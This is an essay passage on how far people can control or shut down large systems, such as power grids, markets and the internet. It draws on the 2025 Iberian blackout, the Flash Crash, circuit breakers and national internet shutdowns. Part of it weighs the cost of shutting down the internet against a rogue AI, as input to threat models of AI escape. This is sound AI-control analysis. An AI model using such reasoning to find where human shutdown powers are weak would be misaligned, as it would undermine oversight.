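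Soon after 12:32 the voltage began to climb quickly. Large wind and solar farms had just cut their output by about 500 megawatts (MW). Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they were now absorbing less of it, when absorbing more would have helped hold the voltage down. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Nineteen seconds later another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz, and within two more seconds another 928 MW across several regions. Each loss raised the voltage further and set off the next. By 12:33:24 the last link to France had disconnected and the system had collapsed.

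More than 50 million people lost power. Digital Substation reports that the entire load was lost, 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. The rest of Europe was barely affected.

Relays cut off customers as designed, but this could not stop the collapse. Disconnecting customers makes up for missing power, but it also lightens the load on the lines, which raises the voltage, and the voltage was already too high. More inertia, the energy stored in spinning machines, would not have helped either. The American research institute EPRI (2025) noted that Spain and Portugal had plenty of inertia that day and enough reserves to cover a loss of 2 GW. In the panel's simulations, the two countries still fell out of step with the rest of Europe when inertia was higher.

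The failure closely fits Chin and colleagues' conditions for control. The control loop was too slow because staff had to manually connect the equipment that absorbs reactive power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) shows that only about 58 per cent of this equipment's capacity was connected at 12:32. The operators also lacked the right range of responses because they had built their emergency defences around frequency.

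Many generators had protective settings that disconnected them sooner than the rules allowed. According to Gouverneur (2025), in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, the Granada transformer disconnected when the voltage on the transmission side was 417.9 kilovolts, although Spain's limit was 435. Some conventional stations had also failed to provide the voltage support the operator expected, and faced no financial penalty for it.

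People lost control of the Iberian grid for a day, and engineers could explain afterwards how it happened. The panel considers the remedies already technically feasible. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* similarly argues that a grid running mostly on renewables can be safe if the engineering is right. But no European blackout had happened this way before, and nobody had prepared for it. Operators could not see the rooftop solar panels that switched off automatically as the voltage rose. Thousands of households had changed the grid by installing such panels, without anyone deciding how it should change, which seems to fit Lee's account.

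### Starting from nothing

Most power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can start. After a total blackout, operators therefore perform a black start, beginning with a few stations that can start alone, usually hydroelectric ones. They connect a small group of customers to each station to form an island, keep supply and demand equal within it, and gradually join the islands together. If they connect too many customers at once, the island collapses and they have to begin again.

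Balkan Green Energy News' *Blackout in Spain, Portugal started with 2200 MW power production loss* reports that restoration began at 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse. Spain drew power from France and Morocco. Attempts to restart the grid without outside power, known as black starts, failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to re-energise those regions from their neighbours. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00.

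Spain's markets and competition regulator, the CNMC, later called the recovery "swift and effective". It also found that nobody had tested the whole process and that some of the stations in the plans were unavailable when operators needed them, according to González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*. The panel wants realistic black-start tests every three years.

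### Changing the rules

Spain took nearly five years to bring new rules on voltage control from proposal to first use. The CNMC (2025) traces the rules to a proposal that Red Eléctrica made in June 2021. The regulator had doubts about the design, so it ran two trials, one of which showed that renewable generators could adjust voltage actively and cheaply. Red Eléctrica submitted a new version in March 2024, and the CNMC approved it on 12 June 2025, about six weeks after the blackout. Wind and solar farms began following voltage instructions in real time on 17 March 2026. By the end of October, 15 GW had qualified to do so, less than half of the possible 32.5 GW (Acosta, 2026, *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables*).

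Temporary fixes came faster: Red Eléctrica, the grid operator, ran more gas-fired power plants to hold the voltage steady, and consumers paid the extra cost. In October the regulator, CNMC (2025), approved urgent changes to operating procedures to limit sudden voltage swings, for up to three months. The law firm GA-P (2026) describes a further change to those procedures in January.

The operator, Red Eléctrica, also answers to others. The regulator, the CNMC, cut its performance payment for 2025 by 84 per cent, citing its heavy use of gas and its forecasting errors (Economía Digital, *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas*, 2026). When the company asked to spend another €607 million on voltage control and oscillations, the CNMC complained that it had not carried out investments already in the plan (Monforte, *La CNMC critica la falta de ejecución de las inversiones planificadas*,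 2026). The Spanish government is supervised too. The European Commission has opened a case against Spain for missing a January 2026 deadline to update its blackout plan (RTVE, *Bruselas abre expediente a España por no actualizar su plan de respuesta*, 2026). This supervision did not prevent the blackout, but it gave several bodies the power to demand repairs.

### Direction over decades

Governments have also changed what grids are for and who owns them. The British Parliament's laws had left London with 65 utilities and 10 frequencies. In 1926, Parliament created a Central Electricity Board, which built a national grid and moved the country towards a single frequency of 50 Hz. Parliament nationalised the industry in the 1940s and privatised most of it around 1990. Voters and ministers argued about each change.

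Most American states chose regulation instead. In 1907, Wisconsin and New York set up commissions to regulate electricity companies, and other states followed. A company usually got a monopoly in its area and in return had to serve everyone there at prices the commission approved.

It is less clear whether state commissions controlled the electricity companies or the companies controlled them. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's electricity company, asked for state regulation in 1898, partly because it would protect companies like his from competitors and from city governments that wanted to take them over. The economists George Stigler and Claire Friedland compared states with and without commissions, and in 1962 reported finding no significant effect on electricity prices.

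Governments had more success with a goal that was easier to check. In the mid-1930s, only about one in ten American farms had electricity from the grid, because companies saw little profit in running lines to scattered houses. The federal government lent farmers' cooperatives money to build the lines, and by the early 1950s about nine in ten farms had power.

Britain's exit from coal is a recent example of society controlling the grid. Coal supplied about 40 per cent of the country's electricity in 2012. The government set a minimum price on power stations' carbon emissions in 2013, announced in 2015 that it would end coal power by 2025, and later brought the deadline forward to October 2024. The last coal station, Ratcliffe-on-Soar, closed on 30 September 2024, 142 years after Britain's first public coal-fired station opened in London.

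Barnett and colleagues could reply that coal was easy to refuse because gas did the same job. This is partly right, since Britain had plenty of gas-fired power stations, wind power was getting cheaper, and European pollution rules were already closing old coal plants. But the carbon price helped make gas cheaper to burn than coal, and ministers chose that price. Existing trends helped them, but they still reached their stated goal a year early. The change took about twelve years and didn't require a war, which counts against Hughes's view of what it takes to divert a system with momentum.

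Britain closed its coal power stations, but humanity as a whole burned more coal in 2024 than in any earlier year. The closures also did not remove the carbon dioxide the stations had already emitted, much of which will stay in the atmosphere for centuries.

Some early choices have proved almost impossible to change. Grids work well at either 50 or 60 Hz, and which one a country uses depends largely on whose equipment it bought first. Tokyo bought German generators in the 1890s and Osaka bought American ones, so eastern Japan still runs at 50 Hz and western Japan at 60. When the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 shut down power stations in the east, the converters between the two halves could carry only about 1 GW, so power companies in the west could do little to help, and the Tokyo area had rolling blackouts.

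Southern California switched from 50 to 60 Hz in the 1940s, when it had far fewer machines to convert. Japan has chosen to build more frequency converters instead. This is a mild form of Collingridge's dilemma, because the harm appears only in emergencies and a country can pay to avoid most of it.

People can steer a grid while it keeps running, judging by coal and the Spanish rules, but they should expect to wait years for the result. The claim is right that no one planned the grid's whole development from London's first power station to today, but people did plan many of the changes along the way.

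### When the power stays off

Operators can easily shut down a grid, and they can cut power to a district, including any data centres in it, within seconds. They avoid doing so for long because people can die, as happened in Texas during the blackouts of February 2021.

In February 2021 a winter storm froze gas wells and power stations in Texas while people turned up their heating. Early on 15 February the grid's frequency, normally 60 Hz in the United States, fell to about 59.3 Hz. It stayed that low for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine, more generators could have disconnected to avoid damage. The grid operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to cut off customers, which removed up to 20 GW of demand at the worst point. The cuts prevented a collapse that ERCOT's chief executive said could have lasted weeks or longer.

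More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, some for days. The state health department counted 246 deaths from the storm, about two thirds of them from exposure to cold. The outage did not cause every death, since some victims died on icy roads. A BuzzFeed News analysis of excess deaths put the storm's toll at around 700. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the losses at $80 billion to $130 billion.

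That harm came from cutting off part of one state for less than a week. Although people can switch the grid off, they can hardly live without it. Most hospitals and telephone masts can't run for long on their batteries or diesel generators, and the pumps that supply water and fuel need electricity too.

### A system with no aims

The Iberian cascade spread in seconds despite every automatic defence, but no part of the grid was trying to spread it. Kenton and colleagues' test is whether a system would adapt if its actions affected the world differently. A protective relay disconnects a generator when the voltage passes a set level, which normally keeps the equipment safe. On 28 April each disconnection pushed the voltage higher and put the remaining equipment in more danger, but the relays kept disconnecting generators, so they fail the test.

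The people involved with a grid do have aims. Companies lobby to protect their investments, and those that generate power look for the most profitable way to follow the rules. Some people attack grids deliberately. In December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. They also wiped some of the companies' computers to slow the repairs. Staff drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, restoring power within hours. The grid itself worked as well for them as it had for the hackers.

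## How far society controls markets

A market economy has no equivalent of the electric grid's control room, so markets are the strongest example for anyone who says that nobody controlled the older systems. The classic explanation of how markets work without one is Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which argues that the knowledge an economy depends on never exists in one place. A shipper knows which boat will sail half empty this week, and an estate agent knows which house is about to come up for sale. Such facts are too local and short-lived to go into statistics, so a central board that ran the economy from statistics would not have them.

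Prices let people respond to events they don't know about. Hayek's example is tin. Suppose a large mine floods, so tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. A canning factory starts using a thinner coating, a toymaker switches to another metal, and a mine on another continent reopens a poor seam. Few of these people know about the flood, and they don't need to. Hayek calls it a marvel that tens of thousands of people use less of a scarce material "without an order being issued", and adds that nobody designed the system that leads them to do so.

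By Chin and colleagues' definition, nobody controls how the world shares out its tin, because nobody has set a goal for it. Hayek's argument therefore supports the claim when it comes to directing markets in detail, but a government needs much less knowledge to write a general rule. For example, in the mid-1980s the US government cut the lead it allowed in petrol by about 90 per cent. It let refineries trade the right to use the remaining lead, so officials didn't have to work out which refineries could most cheaply do without it.

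Fixing a price takes more knowledge, as the later history of tin shows. For decades an International Tin Council of producing and consuming countries tried to steady the price by buying tin when it was cheap and selling when it was expensive. In the early 1980s the council held the price too high. Brazil, which had not joined, mined more tin, and drinks companies used aluminium cans instead. The council kept buying the surplus until its money ran out in October 1985, and the price roughly halved within months.

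### Closing the exchange

On 31 July 1914, as Europe went to war, the New York Stock Exchange stopped trading and did not fully reopen for four and a half months. Europeans owned many American shares, and every other major exchange had already shut. The exchange's governors feared that Europeans would sell everything in New York and take the money home to pay for the war. *The New York Stock Exchange in the Crisis of 1914* (Noble, 1915), a book by the exchange's president, describes the closure.

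An employee normally opened the exchange by ringing a gong at ten o'clock, but that morning he had orders to wait for the president's instructions. The city's bankers still hadn't decided what they wanted by 9:45, so the governors voted without them and finished at 9:56.

Noble insists that the exchange acted without outside pressure. Silber (2003) doubts this in *What Happened to Liquidity When World War I Shut the NYSE?* At 9:30 the banker J. P. Morgan Jr. had passed on a message from the Treasury Secretary suggesting that the exchange close, and the government then wanted it to stay closed until the new Federal Reserve Banks opened. On either account, a few identifiable people could shut one of the world's largest markets in a quarter of an hour.

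The exchange's officials could not stop people trading. By 11 August they had noticed men loitering in New Street, behind the building. The group grew into a market of about 35 brokers who dealt only in cash. The exchange forbade its members to help settle New Street trades and persuaded the leading newspapers not to print the prices. The *Morning Telegraph*, which mostly covered theatre and horse racing, printed them anyway. Silber found the *Telegraph*'s price lists pasted into the records of the committee that was trying to suppress them.

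From 12 August the exchange also offered an official alternative, in which its clerks matched buyers with sellers, but only at or above the closing prices of 30 July. Suppose a share closed at $100 that day and buyers would now pay only $95. The clerks would have orders to sell but no buyers, while a New Street broker might buy at $94 and sell at $96. Silber examined 71 shares over 28 days and found that New Street offered both buyers and sellers a better deal than the official minimum about 63 per cent of the time.

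New Street was a poor substitute in other ways. The average gap between a broker's buying and selling prices was 2.47 per cent of the share price, up from 1.34 per cent on the exchange before it closed. New Street usually handled 8,000 to 12,000 shares a day in the autumn, while the exchange had traded about 250,000 a day in the same companies before the closure, so most trading did stop. Prices on New Street were only about 2.5 per cent below their July level in September and nearly 9 per cent below it in late October, which suggests that the exchange could have reopened earlier without a crash. But nobody can be sure, because the closure kept many European sellers out.

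The governors reopened the exchange in steps, with bonds on 28 November, some shares on 12 December and the rest on 15 December. They kept minimum prices until 1 April 1915 in case of bad news from the war. During the closure, more than 1,700 people had asked a Wall Street relief committee for work, and investors could not easily sell shares to pay their debts. Noble thought that closing the exchange again for any smaller emergency would be "utterly disastrous".

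A stock exchange is also only a small part of a market economy. After the Russian revolution the Bolsheviks outlawed most private trade, but townspeople got much of their bread from illegal traders who brought in sacks of grain by train. Lenin's government let private trade return in 1921. People can close a marketplace, sometimes for months, but nobody has found a way to stop trade in general, or to feed a large country well without it.

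### Bans and price ceilings

Governments can change what markets do without shutting them down. One case is the ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which Chin and colleagues use as an example of humanity exercising control. In the mid-1980s, companies were selling about a million tonnes of CFCs a year for refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve CFC use by the end of the century. They later agreed to end almost all use by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing ones. Countries have now phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the treaty covers.

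The Montreal Protocol worked partly because it required little of the knowledge that Hayek thought governments lacked. It limited a short list of chemicals made by a few companies, and left refrigerator makers to find their own substitutes. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, and rich countries paid to convert factories in poorer ones.

People still evaded the controls on CFCs. In the mid-1990s smugglers brought CFCs into the United States, where drivers wanted them for old car air conditioners and a tax had made legal supplies expensive. After 2012, emissions of CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, rose by about a quarter when they should have been falling. Scientists noticed the rise in air samples and traced much of it to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions had fallen back by 2019.

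Substitutes made CFCs easier to give up, just as gas made coal easier to give up in Britain. But in 1987 companies had no good substitutes for many uses of CFCs, and they developed them partly because the limits guaranteed that customers would need them. Reversing the damage takes longer than ending the trade. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

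American price controls in the Second World War were a far more ambitious attempt to control markets. In April 1942 the Office of Price Administration ordered businesses to charge no more for most goods than their highest price that March. It also rationed goods such as petrol, sugar and meat, because people wanted to buy more at the fixed low prices than was available. In April 1943 President Roosevelt ordered officials to hold prices where they were. From then until June 1946, official consumer prices rose by only about 2 per cent a year, despite enormous government spending on the war.

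These figures make the policy look better than it was, because they leave out much of the evasion. Butchers sold meat with more fat on it or passed it off as a better grade. Clothing makers stopped producing their cheapest lines. Some drivers bought petrol with forged or stolen coupons. These traders got round maximum prices in much the same way as New Street's brokers had got round a minimum price. Such evasion is hard to police because neither the buyer nor the seller has a reason to report a deal they both want.

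The price controls lapsed at the end of June 1946. Consumer prices rose by about 6 per cent in July alone and by about 15 per cent by December, though part of this increase reflected prices people had already been paying illegally. Congress restored weaker controls in late July, but meat stayed exempt for some weeks. Ranchers rushed cattle to market before the ceilings returned and held animals back afterwards, so butchers' shops emptied. President Truman gave up controlling meat prices in October and most other prices in November.

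The government largely succeeded in restraining prices during the war, but it could not keep them down afterward, when people were less willing to put up with shortages. A government can steer a market more reliably by banning a few things that inspectors can detect than by setting millions of prices that buyers and sellers both want to ignore.

### The Flash Crash

Trading software can respond in a fraction of a second, whereas ranchers took weeks to respond to a price ceiling. On 6 May 2010, such software helped make American share prices collapse and recover in about half an hour. Two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated this "Flash Crash". MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises their report.

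Investors were already worried about Greece's debts that day. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company used a program that was set to sell at 9 per cent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price.

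High trading volume doesn't necessarily mean there are many willing buyers. Suppose a program is set to sell 9% of the volume traded each minute. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program sells 900. If other traders then start passing the same contracts back and forth, the volume might rise to 30,000, and the program would sell 2,700 even though there were no new buyers.

Something similar happened that afternoon. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very rapidly, bought some of the contracts and soon began reselling them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, and it finished in 20 minutes. The fund company had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts using a mixture of methods.

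The price of an E-mini fell about 3 per cent in four minutes and another 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds. At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price began to recover.

By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many firms had built their own pauses into their software, and when the programs stopped together, few buyers were left. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m. After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. A grid operator can't undo a blackout in this way. The cancellations were only roughly fair, because an investor who had sold at 55 per cent below the earlier price still had to bear the loss.

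In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of individual accounts and found that high-frequency traders followed the same trading pattern during the crash as on the three days before. Together with slower firms that also bought and resold within the day, they never held more than 6,000 contracts overall, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000. Another paper called *The Flash Crash*, by Menkveld and Yueshen, suggests that traders who usually keep prices in line across markets stopped doing so, which left the seller to rely on buyers in a single market.

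On these accounts, the market could crash without any program malfunctioning. But one trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, had been breaking the rules. Working from his parents' house in London, he had been placing large orders that he intended to cancel, to make others think that many people wanted to sell. American prosecutors charged him in 2015 and said he had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year.

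### Brakes set in advance

Regulators were far too slow to intervene. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) came out twelve days after the crash, and the full report took almost five months. The five-second trading pause worked because someone had decided beforehand how sharp a fall would trigger it, so nobody had to understand what was happening at the time.

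Exchanges call such automatic halts circuit breakers. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022) recounts how often regulators have had to adjust the market-wide ones. Regulators introduced them in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, and set the first halt to occur when the Dow Jones index fell 250 points, which was then about 12 per cent. As share prices rose, a 250-point fall became a smaller percentage of the index. Regulators raised the limit to 350 points, but when the market reached it in October 1997, the fall was only 4.5 per cent. They then switched to percentages and set the lowest threshold at 10 per cent. In the Flash Crash the market fell 9 per cent, so the breakers did not operate.

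Regulators responded in 2010 by adding breakers for individual shares, which paused trading for five minutes if a price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. In 2012 they also lowered the thresholds for the whole market:

| Fall in the S&P 500 since the previous close | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7 per cent | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13 per cent | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
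| 20 per cent | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the market reached the 7 per cent threshold for the first time, and did so on four days within two weeks. On 16 March this happened one second after the opening. Each time, trading in more than 9,000 securities stopped. Several thousand options trades still went through after the halts, but the exchanges cancelled them.

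It is less clear that the halts calmed traders. On 16 March the market finished 12 per cent down, well below the level that had triggered the halt. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concludes that the halts appear to have reduced volatility without causing harm, and *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, a press release from the World Federation of Exchanges, also reports that circuit breakers work. Exchanges and trading firms had a large part in the first study, and the federation is the exchanges' trade body. The SEC made the breakers permanent, accepting that they had stopped trading as designed and had done no apparent harm, but it called the evidence on volatility "not conclusive".

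A badly designed circuit breaker can cause the selling it is supposed to prevent. In January 2016 China introduced one that paused trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after 7 per cent. The two thresholds were so close that after a pause, investors hurried to sell before the market shut. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators then abandoned the scheme.

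People can restrain a system much faster than they are if they decide in advance when it should stop. Aguirre's slow chief executive, who can't read a thousand decisions a day, could still have her company's trading halt automatically after a set loss. Automatic halts work for exchanges because every trade passes through their computers and a falling price is easy to measure. They are much less useful against harm that no one has thought to measure. Spain's emergency grid defences, for example, monitored frequency when the problem was voltage.

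### Adapting without a plan

Chinese investors, New Street brokers and American ranchers all changed their behaviour because of a rule, a problem regulators face constantly. For example, a United Nations scheme once gave carbon credits to factories for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that is a waste product of making a common refrigerant. The credits were worth far more than it cost to destroy the gas, and some factories appear to have made extra refrigerant to have more waste to destroy. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

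It is the people in a market who adapt to a rule, and they want different things, though to an official whose rule has just backfired it can look as if the market is defending itself. The ranchers of 1946 would pass Kenton and colleagues' test for agency, since they sold early because they expected the price ceilings to return and would have waited if they had expected the opposite. They wanted high prices and shoppers wanted cheap meat, and together they emptied the butchers' shops, although nobody was trying to do that.

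This gives regulators an advantage they would not have against an opponent with a plan, because they can usually stop an evasion by making it unprofitable. CFC smugglers had no interest in defeating the Montreal Protocol itself, so they had no reason to continue once the trade stopped making money. An opponent determined to defeat the treaty might have carried on at a loss, waited for the inspectors to lose interest, or looked for another way to damage the ozone layer. Some market participants do plan like this, including cartels and large corporations, but a market as a whole does not deliberately accept losses for the sake of a later gain.

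Markets can still be very hard to govern. In the autumn of 1946, Truman had the legal authority to control meat prices, but ranchers didn't need a leader or a common plan to make him lift the controls, because each of them only had to keep some cattle off the market.

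## How far society controls the internet

No central operator runs the internet. It consists of more than 70,000 separate networks, owned by phone companies, universities, governments and firms such as Google. Each owner runs its own network and decides what equipment to buy and which other networks to connect to. The networks can exchange traffic because they all follow the same protocols, which are technical rules for addressing data and passing it on.

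When a phone sends a photograph, it splits the file into small packets and labels each one with the numerical address of its destination. Routers, the machines that join networks, pass the packets along. They choose a path using announcements that networks make to their neighbours under the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Suppose a university in Nairobi holds a block of addresses. Its routers announce the block to its internet provider, the provider's routers repeat the announcement to their neighbours, and within minutes routers in Norway have a path to Nairobi, and often several. If an anchor breaks an undersea cable, the affected networks withdraw the routes that used it and traffic moves to the remaining paths.

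Nobody has to approve a routing announcement, so false ones can spread. In February 2008 the Pakistani government ordered internet providers to block YouTube, and Pakistan Telecom did so by announcing itself as the route to YouTube's addresses. The announcement leaked abroad, and much of the world lost YouTube for about two hours. No authority could overrule Pakistan Telecom, and the outage ended only when the company's provider in Hong Kong stopped passing on the false route.

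Two organisations coordinate most of what the networks need to have in common. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes protocols but can't make anyone adopt them, and anyone can join its discussions. ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California, manages the top level of the naming system, which includes endings such as .com and .ru, and gives large blocks of addresses to five regional registries. The US government supervised ICANN's work under a contract until 2016.

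ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, has little power to cut a country off. Days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Ukrainian government asked ICANN to cancel the .ru domain and shut down the copies of the internet's top-level directory that ran in Russia. ICANN refused, saying it had no authority to impose sanctions. Even if it had agreed, the cables would still have carried Russian traffic, and Russian providers could have switched to a directory of their own.

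### Disconnecting a country

A government can cut its own country off from the internet, which ICANN couldn't do to Russia, by ordering the companies that run the international connections to stop carrying traffic. The companies can withdraw their routes, so that the rest of the world has no path to the country's addresses, or leave the routes in place and discard the packets.

Shortly after midnight on 28 January 2011, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak, Egypt began withdrawing the routes that connected its networks to the rest of the internet. *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* (Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues, 2013) used routing records to show that roughly 2,500 of the country's 2,928 visible blocks of addresses disappeared within 20 minutes. A few large companies handled Egypt's foreign connections, and most of the undersea cables led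 to one exchange controlled by the state telecoms company. One network stayed up until 31 January, possibly because its customers included the stock exchange and two big banks.

Service returned on 2 February, after more than five days. The OECD, a think tank for mostly rich countries, estimated the cost at $18 million a day, or about $90 million in all (Associated Press, *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says*, 2011). Mubarak was able to cut the connection, but this did not stop the protests, and Dainotti and colleagues think it may even have brought more people onto the streets. He resigned on 11 February.

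Afghanistan's Taliban government cut off the whole country from the internet for the first time on 29 September 2025. It had already shut down fibre-optic connections in as many as 15 provinces to "prevent immorality". Madory takes this to mean online lessons for women and girls in *Afghanistan Downs Internet to "Prevent Immorality"* (2025). The national shutdown also cut telephone service and stopped flights. Banks, businesses and schools closed, according to CADE's *Internet restored in Afghanistan after 48-hour shutdown* (2025). United Nations staff later documented delays in hospitals and aid deliveries. The government restored service after 48 hours without explaining the shutdown.

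Iran has gone much further. It disconnected its 90 million people for about three weeks in January 2026, during protests that it put down violently, and again on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked. The second shutdown lasted 88 days. Cloudflare (2026), a company that carries traffic for many websites, saw Iranian traffic fall to well under 1 per cent of its earlier level. Most of Iran's routes stayed in place, so the government probably had the packets filtered out rather than withdrawing the routes. Filtering is harder to detect from abroad and makes it easier to let some people through.

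The government was also learning to limit the damage to itself. IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) reports that the January shutdown disrupted Iran's domestic network, which carries local banking and other services. In February that network kept working. Officials and favoured journalists had SIM cards with full access to the global internet, and approved businesses could later buy a service called Internet Pro. In *Iran's Internet Blackout* (2026), Madory points out that such exceptions reduce the pressure on a government to reconnect everyone else.

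The shutdown was still very expensive. Associated Press' *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) reports that a member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce estimated direct losses of $30 million to $40 million a day and indirect losses of perhaps twice as much. Over 88 days, the direct losses would come to between $2.6 billion and $3.5 billion. At times a gigabyte of data in Tehran cost about a hundred times its normal price. Some of the harm outlasted the shutdown. DW's *Iran turns internet back on, but old restrictions remain* (2026) describes women in small towns who had sold dried fruit or handmade clothes online and lost their businesses. Filterwatch (2026) reports that two days after the shutdown ended, international traffic had recovered to only about 60 per cent of its level before January.

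Many other governments also impose shutdowns. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), the latest annual count from the campaign group Access Now, records at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 the year before. The count includes regional cuts and blocks on single platforms, so most of the 313 were far smaller than Iran's.

Satellites are beginning to weaken this power. A terminal for Starlink, which Elon Musk's SpaceX runs, connects to the outside world without going through any Iranian company. Iran jams the signals, hunts for terminals with drones and patrols, and imprisons people for owning them, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Iran targets Starlink as ‘tool of war’* (2026). In September 2026 a deputy communications minister said that if Starlink spread widely, the state would have to cut off the electricity instead. Digital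 Impact Lab (2026), in *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*, reads this as an attempt to scare buyers, since a power cut would also stop the government's own work, and terminals with batteries might stay online anyway. Starlink doesn't put its Iranian users in control, because SpaceX can disconnect any terminal.

### Why nobody can switch off the whole

Every government could in principle do what Iran did, but each order would cover only the networks in one country, so switching off the whole internet would require governments to act together. If 150 governments disconnected tomorrow, the networks in the other 45 or so countries would reroute their traffic and keep working. Countries that stayed connected would also gain customers from those that didn't, which gives each government a reason to let others go first. Even in the 150 disconnected countries, domestic networks would keep running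 unless somebody shut those down too.

A global internet shutdown in response to a rogue AI would be expensive. The OECD estimated that the services Egypt blocked in 2011 made up 3 to 4 per cent of its economic output. World output is about $110 trillion a year, so the same share would be $9 billion to $12 billion a day. This is probably a large underestimate, because most countries now rely on the internet far more than Egypt did then, including for card payments, hospital records and the control rooms of other infrastructure.

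So reversibility depends on who is trying to shut the internet down. A state can halt it within its borders in minutes and can live without most of it for weeks or months, at great expense that falls mostly on other people. No person or organization can halt the whole internet, and it is hard to see how one could without years of preparation.

### A slow change and a fast one

The IETF has spent three decades trying to replace the internet's addresses. The original addresses are 32 bits long, which allows about 4.3 billion of them, fewer than one for each person alive. In the 1990s the IETF published IPv6, which has 128-bit addresses, enough for about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The central pool of old addresses ran out in February 2011. Yet only about half of Google's users now reach it over IPv6, and IPv6's share of web requests is nearer to 30 per cent.

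Hardly anyone opposed the move to IPv6, but a device with only a new address can't connect directly to one with only an old address. A company that adopts IPv6 therefore has to run both systems until nearly everyone else has moved. It pays for this straight away and gets little in return. Meanwhile, engineers found ways for hundreds of households to share one old address, which made the shortage bearable. India moved faster than most countries, largely because the phone company Jio built a huge new mobile network in the 2010s and used IPv6 from the start. By contrast, nearly all of Iran's IPv6 addresses vanished from the routing tables in January 2026, and Cloudflare found they were still missing in late May.

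Changes to the internet happen faster when a few companies can impose them. In 2015, about two fifths of web pages loaded over an encrypted connection. The browser makers Google and Mozilla then began to mark unencrypted pages as insecure, and a non-profit gave website owners the certificates they needed for free. By 2020, the share of pages loaded over an encrypted connection had risen to about four fifths.

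China is the best example of a government steering the internet, though many people doubted in 2000 that it could. In March of that year, President Bill Clinton compared the task to nailing jelly to a wall. China now blocks Google, Facebook, YouTube, Wikipedia and most large foreign news sites, and Chinese companies have built replacements that hundreds of millions of people use. The law makes those companies responsible for what users post, so they employ their own censors.

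The filters sit mainly in the networks that connect China to the rest of the world. Some return a false answer when a computer looks up the address of a banned site. Others scan for forbidden words and send both ends a forged instruction to close the connection. Dainotti and colleagues report that early researchers found the connection could continue if both computers ignored the forged instruction. The filtering has never blocked everything, and many people get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which uses an encrypted connection to hide the sites they visit.

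The filters work anyway, partly because most people don't try to get past them. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free software that bypassed the filters and followed them for 18 months. Nearly half never used it, and almost none of the rest spent time on blocked foreign news sites. When the researchers gave some students a temporary incentive to read foreign news, those students kept reading it after the incentive ended, and their political views changed considerably. This suggests that censorship keeps people from information that would change their minds, even when it is easy to bypass. Students at elite universities may be unusual, but they could probably have bypassed the filters without help more easily than most people.

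The Chinese government also seems to choose its targets carefully. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected millions of Chinese social media posts in 2011 and checked which ones later disappeared. Censors often left up harsh criticism of officials but usually removed posts that might bring people together on the streets. Heavier blocking can backfire. When China blocked Instagram during the Hong Kong protests of 2014, many Instagram users got VPNs, and some then joined Twitter and Facebook, which China had already blocked for years.

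Part of the difference between IPv6 and the Chinese filters is legal power, since the Chinese government can close a company and the IETF can only publish a document. Their goals also require different degrees of cooperation. Censors need the cooperation of one country's networks, while a new address is of little use until both ends of a connection support it. People can therefore change the internet quickly where a state or a few firms control the relevant parts, but very slowly where thousands of independent owners have to act together. Clinton wrongly assumed that nobody could control a large part of the internet because nobody controlled all of it.

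### A network that came to depend on a few firms

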